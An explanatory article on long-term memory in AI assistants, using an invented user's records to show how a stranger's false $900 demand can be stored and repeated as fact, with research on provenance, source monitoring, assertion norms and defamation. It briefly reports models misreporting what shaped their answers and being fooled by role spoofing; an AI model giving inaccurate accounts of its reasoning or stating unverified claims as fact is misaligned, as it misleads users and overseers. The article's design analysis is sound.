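# Grounded and unverified claims in AI memory: how to keep what others said from being stated as fact

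## How an assistant stores and retrieves what people tell it

Some AI assistants have long-term memory, which means they keep information from one conversation and use it in later ones. The language model inside such an assistant cannot do this by itself, because it works only on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers therefore add a memory store, a set of records that the assistant keeps between conversations and can look up. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a memory product of that name, gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian. Memory should keep the assistant from suggesting chicken in the next session.

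Many assistants also read the user's email and documents, so their memory can include the words of third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the assistant. A claim in memory is grounded if it rests on something the user wrote or the system recorded, and unverified if its only support is what a third party said. Grounded claims can still be false, because users make mistakes, and unverified claims are often true. The two kinds can look identical when the model reads them, so it may state an unverified claim as fact.

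### Five records about Alice

Suppose that Alice uses an assistant with access to her email. After a few weeks, its memory store contains these five records.

| | Content | Who wrote it | The truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice is vegetarian | Alice, in chat | True |
| 2 | Dinner has moved to Saturday | Alice's sister, by email | True |
| 3 | Alice owes $900 | An unknown biller, by email | False |
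| 4 | Alice's accountant, having seen the biller's email, says the bill is real | Alice, in chat | The accountant did say so, but the bill is not real |
| 5 | "Alice owes $900" | The assistant, in its own weekly summary | False |

Both emails come from third parties, but one is correct and useful, so an assistant that ignored all incoming mail would send Alice to dinner on the wrong day. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested memory systems on invented users whose inboxes held a similar mix of ordinary news from relatives and false demands for payment.

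Three of the five records concern the debt, and all three go back to one email from the biller, a stranger. The accountant was reacting to that email, and the assistant wrote its summary from the week's messages. Someone who only counted the records might mistakenly conclude that the biller, the accountant and the assistant all agree.

### From message to record

An assistant gets information by several routes. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a feature called "communication memory", which Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025) describes as information derived from the user's chats, emails and meetings. An assistant's memory can also draw on the tasks it carries out. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works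 everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, what comes up in a task in Cowork, the company's tool for delegating work, carries back into chat.

An email can affect an answer without being stored as a memory record. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Google's Gemini app can search Gmail and Google Photos when the user asks something. A user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) by orders of magnitude, so Google's software selects and synthesizes pieces that will fit.

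Most memory systems do the condensing earlier, when the information arrives. This step is consolidation: software, usually a language model, rewrites conversations or documents into short records. Chhikara and colleagues set out their version in detail. The system takes the latest message and the one before it, typically something the user wrote and the assistant's reply. It adds a running summary of the whole conversation and, in the paper's experiments, ten earlier messages for context. A language model then extracts a set of candidate facts from the new exchange. For each candidate, the system looks up the ten most similar records already in the store, and the model chooses one of four operations:

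- add the candidate as a new record;
- update an existing record with the new information;
- delete an existing record that the candidate contradicts;
- change nothing.

Two details of this procedure matter for Alice. The input includes the assistant's own replies, so a candidate fact can come from something the assistant wrote. When the system considers an update, the published algorithm compares how much information the old and new versions contain, but not who stated them.

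Commercial assistants differ in when they consolidate memories. Claude saves short entries by topic while the user chats, whereas an older version wrote a summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT works partly in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of its 2026 memory system, describes a process that combines many conversations and revises the result as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a memory changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This update is sensible and usually correct, but the user may never have written the second sentence, and it would be false if the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it.

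A basic weakness of consolidation is that the system must select what to keep before users ask their questions. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the write-before-query barrier. In the paper's example, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", which is accurate but useless when the user asks whether a snack is safe. A summary can just as easily lose the identity of a claimant, the person or source that originally made a claim. For example, a system storing an email about $900 may keep the amount and drop the sender, which becomes the most important detail when Alice asks what she owes.

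### Kinds of store

Memory systems vary a good deal in how they organize their records. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve of them and found that none was best for every kind of task. It also found that each layer of abstraction, such as summarizing or extracting facts, discards some information. The lost information may include provenance, the record of where a claim came from, who made it and how it changed on the way. Three designs cover most of the range of memory systems.

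A **full transcript** keeps every message as it arrived. The biller's address and exact wording are still there, but the model has to read far more text to find them.

A **list of extracted facts** holds short, separate statements. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies this as "flat" memory because the store does not represent links between its units. The basic version of Mem0 works this way, and its entry for the biller's email could be as short as "Alice owes $900".

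A **graph of typed links** stores people, places and things as points and labels the connections between them. Mem0 also has a graph version, which might connect "Alice" to "San Francisco" with the label "lives in". Whether a graph records who made a claim depends on the types of link its designer provides. A graph could connect Alice to $900 with the label "owes", without recording who said she owes it. The graph that Spencer tested stores a third party's statement only as a claim, linked to the person who made it.

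Designers can also combine summaries with the original log. Zhu and colleagues built TierMem, which keeps the log in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes short summaries that point back to them. It answers from the summaries when they suffice and opens the pages when they do not. On LoCoMo, a set of test questions about long conversations, the summaries alone gave 75.5% accuracy and the original log gave 87.3%. TierMem reached 85.1% while reading less than half as much text per question as the system that always used the log. So a system can keep the originals without reading them in full each time, at least for questions of this type. LoCoMo does not test whether an answer attributes a claim to the person who made it.

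Keeping a path to the original conversation also matters because a record can remain after the conversation is deleted. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Claude's current version leaves the related entries in place. Users of both can delete the entries separately. If a record doesn't note its source and the user has deleted the original conversation, there may be nowhere left to look up who made the claim.

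### From record to answer

In retrieval, the system selects records that seem relevant to Alice's question and adds them to the text the model reads before answering. A common method is to convert the question and the records into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and pick the records closest to the question. For "What do I owe?", the closest matches will probably be the biller's email, the accountant's opinion and the weekly summary. This similarity depends on what a record is about, so a false demand for money can match the question as closely as a genuine one.

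The model then reads the selected records as plain text. Microsoft says Copilot's saved memories "become part of the context" for generating responses. Chhikara and colleagues published the prompt they used to test Mem0, which contains only instructions, the question and two lists of timestamped memories, one for each speaker. The instructions tell the model to pay attention to dates and to prefer the most recent memory if memories contradict each other. No instruction covers whether a speaker was passing on someone else's claim.

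Preferring the newest record is reasonable for the dinner, where the sister's email should override the earlier date. But it is a poor rule for the debt, because if Alice had written a month ago that she had no unpaid bills, the biller's later email would override her statement.

Now suppose that consolidation has removed the sources from all five of Alice's records. The model might receive this:

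> Alice is vegetarian.
> Dinner is on Saturday.
> Alice owes $900.
> Alice's $900 bill is real.
> Alice owes $900.

These lines don't show which claims Alice knows to be true of herself and which a stranger wants her to believe. A more capable model would not solve this, because it would no longer have that information. Once a system stores a memory without recording its source and the changes made to it, later checks can inspect "only its surface content" (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*).

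A good answer to "What do I owe?" would be something like "I don't have a confirmed debt on record. A biller I can't identify emailed you asking for $900. You told me your accountant saw the email and thinks the bill is real, but I have nothing else to support it. I'd check it before paying." This gives Alice everything in the store that bears on her question, including the accountant's view, and leaves out the weekly summary, which adds no evidence of its own. "You owe $900" would be a bad answer because it states the biller's claim as fact. To produce the good answer, the model needs information about who sent the email, what the accountant had seen and where the summary came from. One way to supply this is to record who made each claim when it arrives and to return grounded and unverified claims separately.

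Length limits can also work against the good answer. Mem0's test prompt includes an instruction to answer in fewer than five or six words, which is enough for "You owe $900" but not for naming the biller and explaining the accountant's opinion.

Mem0's extraction step also takes in the assistant's replies, so the bad answer, "You owe $900", could become a new record with the assistant as its author. ChatGPT can display a list of sources below a response, which may include the email that contributed to it. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and it only helps users who are already suspicious enough to look.

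### How this differs from hallucination

The biller could be a fraudster, but Alice could get the same bad answer if a clinic had simply typed the wrong address. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that memory products turn hedged remarks into flat facts during ordinary consolidation, and concluded that "No attacker is needed". Google reports comparable mistakes from its own testing. Venkatachary describes how Gemini might take a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets as evidence of the user's taste, when the user bought them as a present for a brother. It may also assume from a confirmation email that the user attended an event, and miss the later cancellation. The emails in these cases are genuine, but the software infers more from them than they support.

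The model can also give this false answer without making anything up. Hallucination usually means that a model produces something plausible that has no basis in its sources or in fact. "You owe $900" is false, but it does have a basis in the sources. The biller wrote it, the system stored and retrieved it, and the model repeated it accurately.

Memory systems also sometimes invent memories, which is a separate problem. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study from New York University, checked two collections of stored memories against the conversations available when the system wrote them. Many memories seemed at first to lack support only because the system had cited too little of the conversation. After a wider search, 17 to 21% still had none. An auditor can catch these unsupported memories by comparing them with the conversation history. But the same comparison for Alice's debt would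 turn up the biller's email, which includes the amount. The auditor would then have to decide whether the email shows that Alice owes $900 or only that a stranger says she does.

Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between information that influences an output and information that supports it. A false memory can lead an assistant to act without giving it a good reason to. They note that surveys of hallucination tend to classify failures by how the output looks. By that standard, a debt the model invented and a false one it repeated from memory belong together, because both give Alice a confident false sentence. But the two errors need different remedies. A common defence against hallucination is to tell the model to answer only from the text it has retrieved, as Mem0's test prompt does. That instruction wouldn't stop the assistant from repeating "You owe $900" from memory, because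 the claim is in the retrieved text.

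## What a record of authorship shows, and what it leaves open

If a memory store kept the author beside each claim, it would return "Alice owes $900" with the biller's email address attached. That would help a good deal, but it wouldn't show whether Alice owes the money, or even whether the biller sent the email. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes six properties of a stored claim that are easy to confuse. The list is useful on its own, though it is part of a larger design that includes a check on what an assistant may state as fact about its user.

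### Six properties of a stored claim

The table applies the six properties to record 3, the biller's email. It assumes that the mail system has confirmed who sent it.

| Property | Question | Answer for the biller's email |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Is the claim in the store? | Yes |
| Authentication | Did the named author really write it? | Yes |
| Support | Does the evidence meet the standard that the system's designer set? | No, if the standard asks for more than the biller's word |
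| Epistemic status | How does the assistant hold the claim: as observed, stated by the user, reported by someone else, inferred or guessed? | As reported by someone else |
| Disclosure | May this person hear it? | Alice may, but her sister may not |
| Truth | Is it so? | No |

He and Yu define authentication as cryptographic proof that the named author produced the message. Support depends on a policy, which is the set of rules about evidence that designers write for their system. A lenient policy might accept any bill that arrives by email, while a strict one might require a signed contract. The $900 debt would have support under the lenient policy but not the strict one, although Alice's finances are the same in both cases. A system can work out the first five properties from its own records and rules, but truth depends on the outside world, and He and Yu's design isn't meant to decide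 it.

The paper then sets out four implications that fail, using the sign ⇏ for "does not imply". Alice's records supply an example of each:

- Admitted ⇏ true. The store contains "Alice owes $900" in records 3 and 5, and it is false both times.
- Authenticated ⇏ true. A valid signature on the biller's email would prove who sent the demand. The biller could still be lying, or could have confused Alice with another customer.
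- Supported ⇏ true. Suppose the policy accepts an accountant's opinion as sufficient evidence for a bill. Record 4 meets that standard, but the accountant was wrong.
- Not supported ⇏ not true. Suppose instead that the policy accepts only what Alice has confirmed. Her sister's email in record 2 then lacks support, but dinner has still moved to Saturday.

Under He and Yu's rules, an assistant may say that it has no recorded evidence for a claim, but not that the claim is false. An assistant that treated missing support as a sign of falsehood would tell Alice that dinner hadn't moved.

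He and Yu apply similar reasoning to the model itself. A statement doesn't become part of the assistant's history just because the model can produce it. A model can easily write that Alice loves tofu, because many vegetarians do, even though nobody has told the assistant that she does.

Whether the assistant may disclose a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true and well supported. If Alice's sister shares the assistant and asks about Alice's finances, a debt may be none of her business even if the record of it is accurate. A refusal can also reveal information, since "I can't discuss Alice's debts" suggests that she has some. He and Yu therefore let a policy require the same reply whether the store has no record or has one that the person asking may not see.

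### What Alice is in a position to know

How strongly a claim's authorship supports it depends on what the claim is about. Alice's statement about what she wants is nearly conclusive. Her account of what she did last week is good but fallible evidence. She has no special authority on whether a bill is valid, although she may know relevant facts, such as whether she ever visited the clinic that sent it.

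American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement used to prove that its content is true. One exception covers statements about the speaker's current state of mind, such as an intention or a plan. According to the rule's text in H2O's *803(3): State of Mind*, a page from an open legal casebook, this exception does not cover "a statement of memory or belief to prove the fact remembered or believed", except in certain disputes over wills. So a court could use Alice's statement "I plan to pay the clinic on Friday" under the exception as evidence of her plan, but it could not use "I remember paying the clinic" as evidence that she paid.

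The official notes to the hearsay rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), name three factors for evaluating a witness: perception, memory and narration. These largely explain the difference. When Alice says what she wants for dinner, she only has to express herself clearly and honestly. When she says she paid the clinic in May, she could also have misread the confirmation screen or be thinking of another bill. And if she says that the biller's demand is valid, she may have seen only the email and none of the relevant facts.

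A statement that is poor evidence for one thing can also be good evidence for another. New York Courts' *8.41 State of Mind*, part of the state's guide to evidence, notes that a statement may help establish the state of mind of the person who heard it. The biller's email doesn't show that Alice owes $900, but it helps explain why she called her accountant. If she later asks the assistant what that call was about, the email is the right record to use.

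The comparison with courts has limits. A rule of evidence determines what a judge or jury may consider, but they can still disbelieve it. The exception also covers only the speaker's state of mind at the time. "I'm vegetarian" is strong evidence of how Alice saw her diet when she wrote it, but weaker evidence three years later. He and Yu therefore give each claim a period of validity, so that an old preference isn't mistaken for a current one.

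### Cases where the author's name misleads

Record 4 is the clearest case in which the author and the claimant differ. Alice's message contains two claims. The first, that her accountant called the bill real, is grounded because Alice heard it herself. The second, that the bill is real, is the accountant's claim and remains unverified. A store with only an author field would list Alice for both. If consolidation then shortened the record to "Alice's $900 bill is real", with Alice as the author, the accountant's opinion would look like something she knew herself.

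Some memory systems have more than one field for this purpose. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for group chats that records both who provided a piece of information and whom it concerns. In its example, "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice provides the information and it concerns Bob. This is an improvement, but it may not be enough for record 4. Alice provided the information, and the software could reasonably decide that it also concerns her, since it is her bill. Both fields would then contain her name, as they usually do when people talk about themselves, and neither would name the accountant. A third field for the person who made the claim would fix this. The system also keeps every message word for word, so the accountant could still be identified from the original message.

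The same problem arises if Alice pastes the biller's email into the chat and asks what it means. She sent the chat message, but she didn't write the email or endorse it.

A forged sender causes a different kind of error, because the record of authorship is itself wrong. Suppose a stranger writes to Alice under her sister's name and moves the dinner to Friday. If the system copies the displayed name into the record, later checks will show her sister as the author. It would be safer to also store whether the system identified the author by a signed-in account, a verified mail domain or only a displayed name. Even a signed-in account isn't conclusive, since anyone holding Alice's unlocked phone can write as Alice. He and Yu's guarantees assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

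Even without forgery, a memory system can confuse people who share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) combined ten conversations from the LoCoMo test set into one store of 13,435 facts. In three of the conversations, a speaker shared a name with someone else. For questions about those speakers, 54% of the prompts the system assembled contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by the recorded conversation partner cut this to 30% without losing relevant facts.

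A record of authorship can be correct even when the user is wrong. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, mention the everyday difficulty people have in telling whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. If Alice tells the assistant that she has taken her tablets when she hasn't, her claim is grounded but false, and knowing that she made it won't reveal the mistake.

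The case is harder if Alice reads the biller's email, forgets it, and a month later types "I owe $900" in the chat. She is the author, and the sentence mentions nobody else. A rule that treats everything the user writes as grounded would count the debt as fact, even though Alice may be repeating a stranger's claim.

*Epistemological Problems of Memory*, Frise's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a related puzzle about people, called the problem of forgotten defeat. A person can have a reason to doubt a belief, forget the reason and keep the belief. According to one view, seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, so the person may then be justified in the belief. Alice could be in that position about her debt. Her assistant needn't be, because it still has the email and can see that her statement came later. It can't show that she got the figure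 from the email, since she may also have had a letter from a clinic, but it can keep both records with their dates and ask her where the figure came from.

Record 5 is the assistant's own weekly summary, so its author is certain. What the system can vouch for still depends on the subject, much as it does for Alice. A log entry showing that an email arrived at 9:14 on Tuesday records something the system observed, but the summary's "Alice owes $900" only repeats the email. Under a similar rule in He and Yu, even an authenticated message from a user or third party can "ground an attributed report, never a direct observation".

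### Two meanings of "grounded"

So far, "grounded" has described who vouches for a claim. In retrieval research, an answer is usually called grounded if the source text supports it, whoever wrote that text. He and Yu describe such checks as tests of faithfulness to a document. "You owe $900" would pass them because the claim appears in the biller's email.

Even in this usual sense, labelling an answer grounded or not leaves out how it uses its source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial AI systems a short report on a fictional company and asked for its quarterly revenue. All four answers would pass as grounded, but they used the report differently. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million exactly, another quoted some of the surrounding words, and another rounded the figure. The fourth paraphrased, and in doing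 so treated "revenue" as the same as the report's "total revenue", which may not be what the user meant.

Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling the relation between an answer and its source. Their candidate labels include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on extra assumptions. For example, if a text says that the cat sat on the mat, the answer "yes, an animal sat there" depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal. They have not yet settled the list or tested whether people can apply the labels consistently.

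The labels still help with Alice's debt. Suppose the biller wrote "Your balance of $900 is now due." An assistant could quote that sentence, or paraphrase it as "The biller emailed you asking for $900." "You owe $900" is easy to mistake for another paraphrase, but it also assumes the biller is right.

The label for extra assumptions is not a good substitute for an authorship record. Sarkar and colleagues warn that almost any inference can be said to need some unstated premise, so this category could easily grow to cover nearly everything. An assistant relies on one such premise, that the author can be trusted, whenever it treats a text's claim as fact. Recording that premise separately keeps it visible.

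An authorship record can't replace the labels either. Alice wrote that she is vegetarian, so a claim that she avoids gelatine is based on her own words. But it is also based on an assumption that she applies her vegetarianism to sweets, which some people who call themselves vegetarian don't do. The authorship record doesn't show that assumption, but a label for the support relation would.

### Source monitoring in people and language models

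Instead of keeping records, a designer might have the model work out where a claim came from when it answers, as people constantly do. Psychologists call this ability source monitoring, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for understanding it. As Johnson and Mitchell explain, a memory typically has no label giving its origin. People infer the origin from features of the memory, such as how much visual detail it has. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio.

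People also judge where a statement came from by what seems plausible. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are often right, but they fail when a statement is unusual for its source. A stranger's email that reads like a clinic's invoice could easily end up in Alice's memory as a letter from the clinic.

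In an experiment with mock police interviewers, people remembered most of what they heard but often couldn't say who had told them. In *Who Said What?* (Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues, 2024), 102 participants watched recorded interviews with five witnesses to the same fictional assault. Each witness gave four details that no other witness gave. Half the participants also had to write follow-up questions while they watched. After a five-minute distraction, participants answered multiple-choice questions about the 20 details and said which witness had supplied each one. Those who had written questions got 77% of the details right, but got both the detail and the witness right only 34% of the time. For the others, the figures were 83% and 38%. The witnesses were young women with similar stories, which made the task harder than many real ones, and participants took no notes on what the witnesses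 said.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six language models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. For some word pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For others, it received only the first and had to come up with the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had come up with it.

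When the question came immediately after the pair, the models identified their own words 100% of the time. This was easy because the word was still in their context. Results for supplied words varied, partly because some models had failed to copy the word correctly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked where the words came from. Each model did 200 runs in each condition. Without feedback, the models answered "supplied" for 76% of the words they had received and for about 62% of the words they had made up, so they correctly identified only 38% of their own words. Most of the models could hardly tell the two apart and leaned towards "supplied". Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception.

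Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both figures to about 57%, and the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong answer systematically. After the delay, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to whether an answer was correct.

The direction of the error matters for memory because a model that leans towards "supplied" will tend to credit its own words to the user. An assistant relying on such a model could present its own weekly summary as something Alice had said. However, the experiment was quite different from that situation, as it used single words rather than emails, and small or older models that anyone can download. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum text length at the software's default, so the models may not have had access to some early pairs in the longer runs.

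More capable models have related weaknesses. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that recent models judge who sent a passage partly by its style and formatting, even though their input reliably marks the sender.

Asking a model what it relied on is no safer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that no frontier model was accurate across several types of outside information when reporting what had shaped its answer. Among smaller models, Qwen3-8B credited tool outputs, metadata and claimed expertise in about half of the cases where these had made no difference, while a DeepSeek model mostly failed to mention information that had changed its answer. A reader can't always tell from the answer alone, either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a sentence the model read in its context and one it recalled from training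 can look equally plausible.

All this favours recording the author when a message arrives. The mail software then has the sender's address and the chat application has the user's account, so ordinary code can store the author without a model having to infer it. Zheng and colleagues' system uses such code to add the provenance to each record that the language model writes. With DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the system's accuracy on three tests of group conversations was 3 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best standard alternative. With GPT-5.6-luna, it scored lower than plain keyword search on one of the three. The system also differs from the alternatives in several other ways, so the provenance labels may account for only part of the gain.

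Recording the claimant takes more work, because software has to read "my accountant says it's real" and identify whose opinion that is. A language model will probably have to do this, and it will sometimes get it wrong. But if it does this when the message arrives, it at least has the full text to work from.

Retrieval then has to use the authorship that the system recorded. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in group conversations, includes a case in which one participant asked about their own earlier request. Every retrieved memory carried its author's name, but the system searched by topic alone and returned three near-identical posts by a more talkative colleague. It did not retrieve the request, and the assistant gave no answer.

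## Asserting a claim and reporting that someone made it

Suppose retrieval works and the model's input shows that the $900 claim came from a stranger's email. The model still has to choose between "You owe $900" and "An email says you owe $900". The first sentence is true if Alice owes the money, and the second is true if such an email exists. Neither implies the other. Alice could owe a clinic money that nobody has emailed her about, and in fact she has the email but doesn't owe the money.

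The two sentences also commit the speaker to different things. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes asserting a claim as both taking responsibility for justifying it if challenged and giving listeners permission to repeat it on the speaker's authority. If Alice asks "How do you know?", an assistant that stated the debt needs evidence of it, such as a contract, while one that reported the email only needs to show her the email. If the biller later admits a mistake, the first assistant has to take its statement back, but the second doesn't, because its report of the email is still accurate.

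### What entitles a speaker to assert something

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that people should assert only what they know. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement, and why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true. It would also explain why a friend who tells you flatly, before a lottery draw, that your ticket will lose seems to overstep, even though the odds are overwhelming. Likewise, under Williamson's rule, the assistant shouldn't tell Alice "You owe $900" just because 99 in 100 of the bills she receives are genuine.

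Some critics find this too strict. Matt Weiner, in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005), imagines a naval captain who predicts from long experience that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. The captain doesn't know this, but the statement seems proper. Weiner proposes that an assertion only has to be true. He explains the lottery case by arguing that a flat statement suggests the speaker has inside information.

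In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey judges an assertion by whether the claim is reasonable for the speaker to believe. In one of Lackey's examples, a teacher rejects evolution but teaches it after recognizing that the evidence supports it. The teacher neither believes nor knows the claims in the lesson, but seems right to make them. This account suits software because designers can apply it without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

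The three accounts give these answers for Alice's records:

| May the assistant state this as fact? | Knowledge | Reasonable belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is vegetarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dinner has moved to Saturday | Yes, if her sister's email is enough for knowledge | Yes, if the email is really from her sister | Yes |
| Alice owes $900 | No | No, on a stranger's word alone | No |
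| The bill is real | No | Perhaps, on the accountant's word | No |
| The accountant said the bill is real | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts differ on the accountant's opinion. Lackey's might allow the assistant to repeat this false opinion as fact, because an accountant is normally a good source on bills. The assistant could do better by noticing that the accountant had seen only the email.

The other two accounts rule out the false statement, but they are hard to turn into instructions because both require the statement to be true, which an assistant can't determine from its own records. In practice a designer has to write rules about evidence, which amounts to something like Lackey's account, whether or not the designer agrees with it. It may be easier to attribute the opinion, as in the last row. "Your accountant thinks the bill is real" is acceptable on all three accounts, so the assistant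 doesn't have to decide which account is right.

### Whether to believe what others say

The answer in the dinner case depends on a second dispute, about when a listener may believe what someone says. Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid defended a version of this view in the eighteenth century, and Tyler Burge gave it a modern form in *Content Preservation* (1993). Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, think a listener needs independent grounds to trust a speaker, such as having found the speaker reliable before.

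An anti-reductionist memory system would store claims from emails as facts unless something looked wrong. It would record the dinner correctly, and it would also reject the claim about the debt if a request for money from an unknown sender counted as a reason for doubt.

The best objection to this policy is that it makes the listener gullible. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a listener should assess whether a speaker is sincere and competent, not just wait for signs of trouble. The objection is especially strong for email, because anyone with Alice's address can write to her and fraudsters work hard to remove those signs. An anti-reductionist can answer that everyone knows inboxes attract fraud, which is itself a reason for doubt. But that reason applies to almost every email from a stranger, so an anti-reductionist who gives this answer abandons much of the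 default trust they meant to defend.

A reductionist memory would keep third-party claims separate until it had other grounds for them, such as a matching bank record or a long history of accurate messages from the sender. This protects Alice from the biller. The best objection is that people rarely have such grounds. Children learn most of what they know from adults they can't check, and few adults have independent evidence of their own date of birth. Similarly, to check whether Alice's sister is reliable about dinners, the assistant would need records of past dinners, which probably came from her sister's emails too. A new dentist who moved an appointment would have no history to check.

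Fricker replies that a mature listener needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject, but doesn't have to prove that testimony in general is reliable. A verified address belonging to a dental practice that Alice has mentioned might provide those grounds.

Returning unverified claims separately suits reductionists better, but an anti-reductionist could accept it too. They disagree about what a listener may believe, and an assistant that names its source lets Alice decide whether to believe the claim. She may know that her sister is always right about dinner, even if nothing in the store shows it.

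### Languages that require a source

English speakers can leave out how they know something, but speakers of some other languages must mark it in the grammar. Linguists call this marking evidentiality, and Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) is the standard survey. One of its main examples is Tariana, a language of northwest Amazonia. A Tariana speaker who says that José has played football must choose an ending that shows whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from general knowledge or learned of it from someone else.

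Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, connects this to AI memory. In English, words like "reportedly" are optional, so they are easy to cut when software shortens a text. Kwon proposes labelled fields for source and certainty, which would serve the same purpose as the obligatory ending.

An evidential ending marks the type of source behind a claim, not the speaker's confidence in it. In Martina Faller's 2002 study of Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, a speaker uses the ending for reported information to say that some people left the speaker a lot of money, then adds that they left nothing. This isn't a contradiction, because the ending presents the first claim only as something people say. A Quechua speaker could pass on the biller's demand in the same way without endorsing it. But the sister's email and the biller's would both count as reported, so a memory also has to record who made the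 claim.

German has a milder device, a subjunctive verb form that writers can use for reported speech. LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich about Google's AI search summaries, uses it for the arguments of both sides and the ordinary form for the court's own findings. A reader who starts in the middle of a paragraph can tell Google's arguments from the court's conclusions. An English writer would have to keep repeating "Google argued" to make the same distinction.

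### Attribution that still misleads

If the assistant tells Alice, "You reportedly owe $900," it avoids vouching for the debt but doesn't say who claims she owes it. She can't judge the source, and she may think several people have confirmed the claim.

Naming the source only once can also be unclear. Take the answer "According to an email, you have an unpaid clinic bill. It comes to $900. Late fees start on Friday." Only the first sentence names a source. The other two might also report what the email said, or they might be facts the assistant found elsewhere, and the reader can't tell which from the grammar. If the claim matters, the assistant should repeat the attribution or put everything from the email into one sentence.

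The reporting verb can also present a claim as fact, even when the sentence names the source. "The biller reminded you that you owe $900" treats the debt as real, because people can be reminded only of things that are true. "Pointed out" works the same way. Linguists call such verbs factive because a speaker who uses them takes the claim for granted. A biller who writes "As you know, you owe $900" also takes the debt for granted.

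Other verbs make the reader more likely to doubt the claim. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study that included 41 language models, found that "John thinks" made both people and models more inclined to attribute a false belief to John than an indirect cue such as "John looks in the..." did. The study tested inferences about what John believes rather than trust in reports, but it is still a reason to tell Alice that her sister "wrote that dinner is on Saturday" rather than that she "thinks" it is.

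The hardest case is an attribution that is accurate and complete. Alice asks "What do I owe?" and the assistant answers "According to an email, $900." Mandy Simons (2007) discusses similar exchanges, in which someone asks who Louise was with last night and hears "Henry thinks she was with Bill." "She was with Bill" answers the question, and "Henry thinks" only gives the source. Alice asked what she owes, so she will probably hear "$900" as the answer. She may also assume that the assistant wouldn't have mentioned the figure if it had doubts. Adding "I have no other record of this debt" would correct that impression.

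### When repeating a claim makes the speaker liable

Common-law courts have long dealt with the same problem in defamation cases. Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source. Lord Devlin said in the English case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) that, in libel, a hearsay statement is the same as a direct one. To defend the sentence "A neighbour says Bob is a thief" as true, the writer has to prove that Bob is a thief, not just that the neighbour said it. Otherwise anyone could safely spread a rumour by adding "I heard". The rule has exceptions, notably for fair and accurate reports of court proceedings.

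The rule wouldn't help Alice with her own bill, because a statement must reach someone other than the person it is about to count as defamation. The rule could matter if the assistant told her sister about the debt, or told Alice what an email alleged about a neighbour.

Courts had few chances to apply the rule to AI in 2025 and 2026, because the best-known cases involved claims that the software had invented or changed. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a ChatGPT output that was plainly false. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up, so a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. On this reasoning, whether an output counts as an assertion depends partly on what its reader knows, which leaves open how a court would rule if the reader were more trusting.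 Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists reasonable reliance and the significance of disclaimers among the questions the judgment raises.

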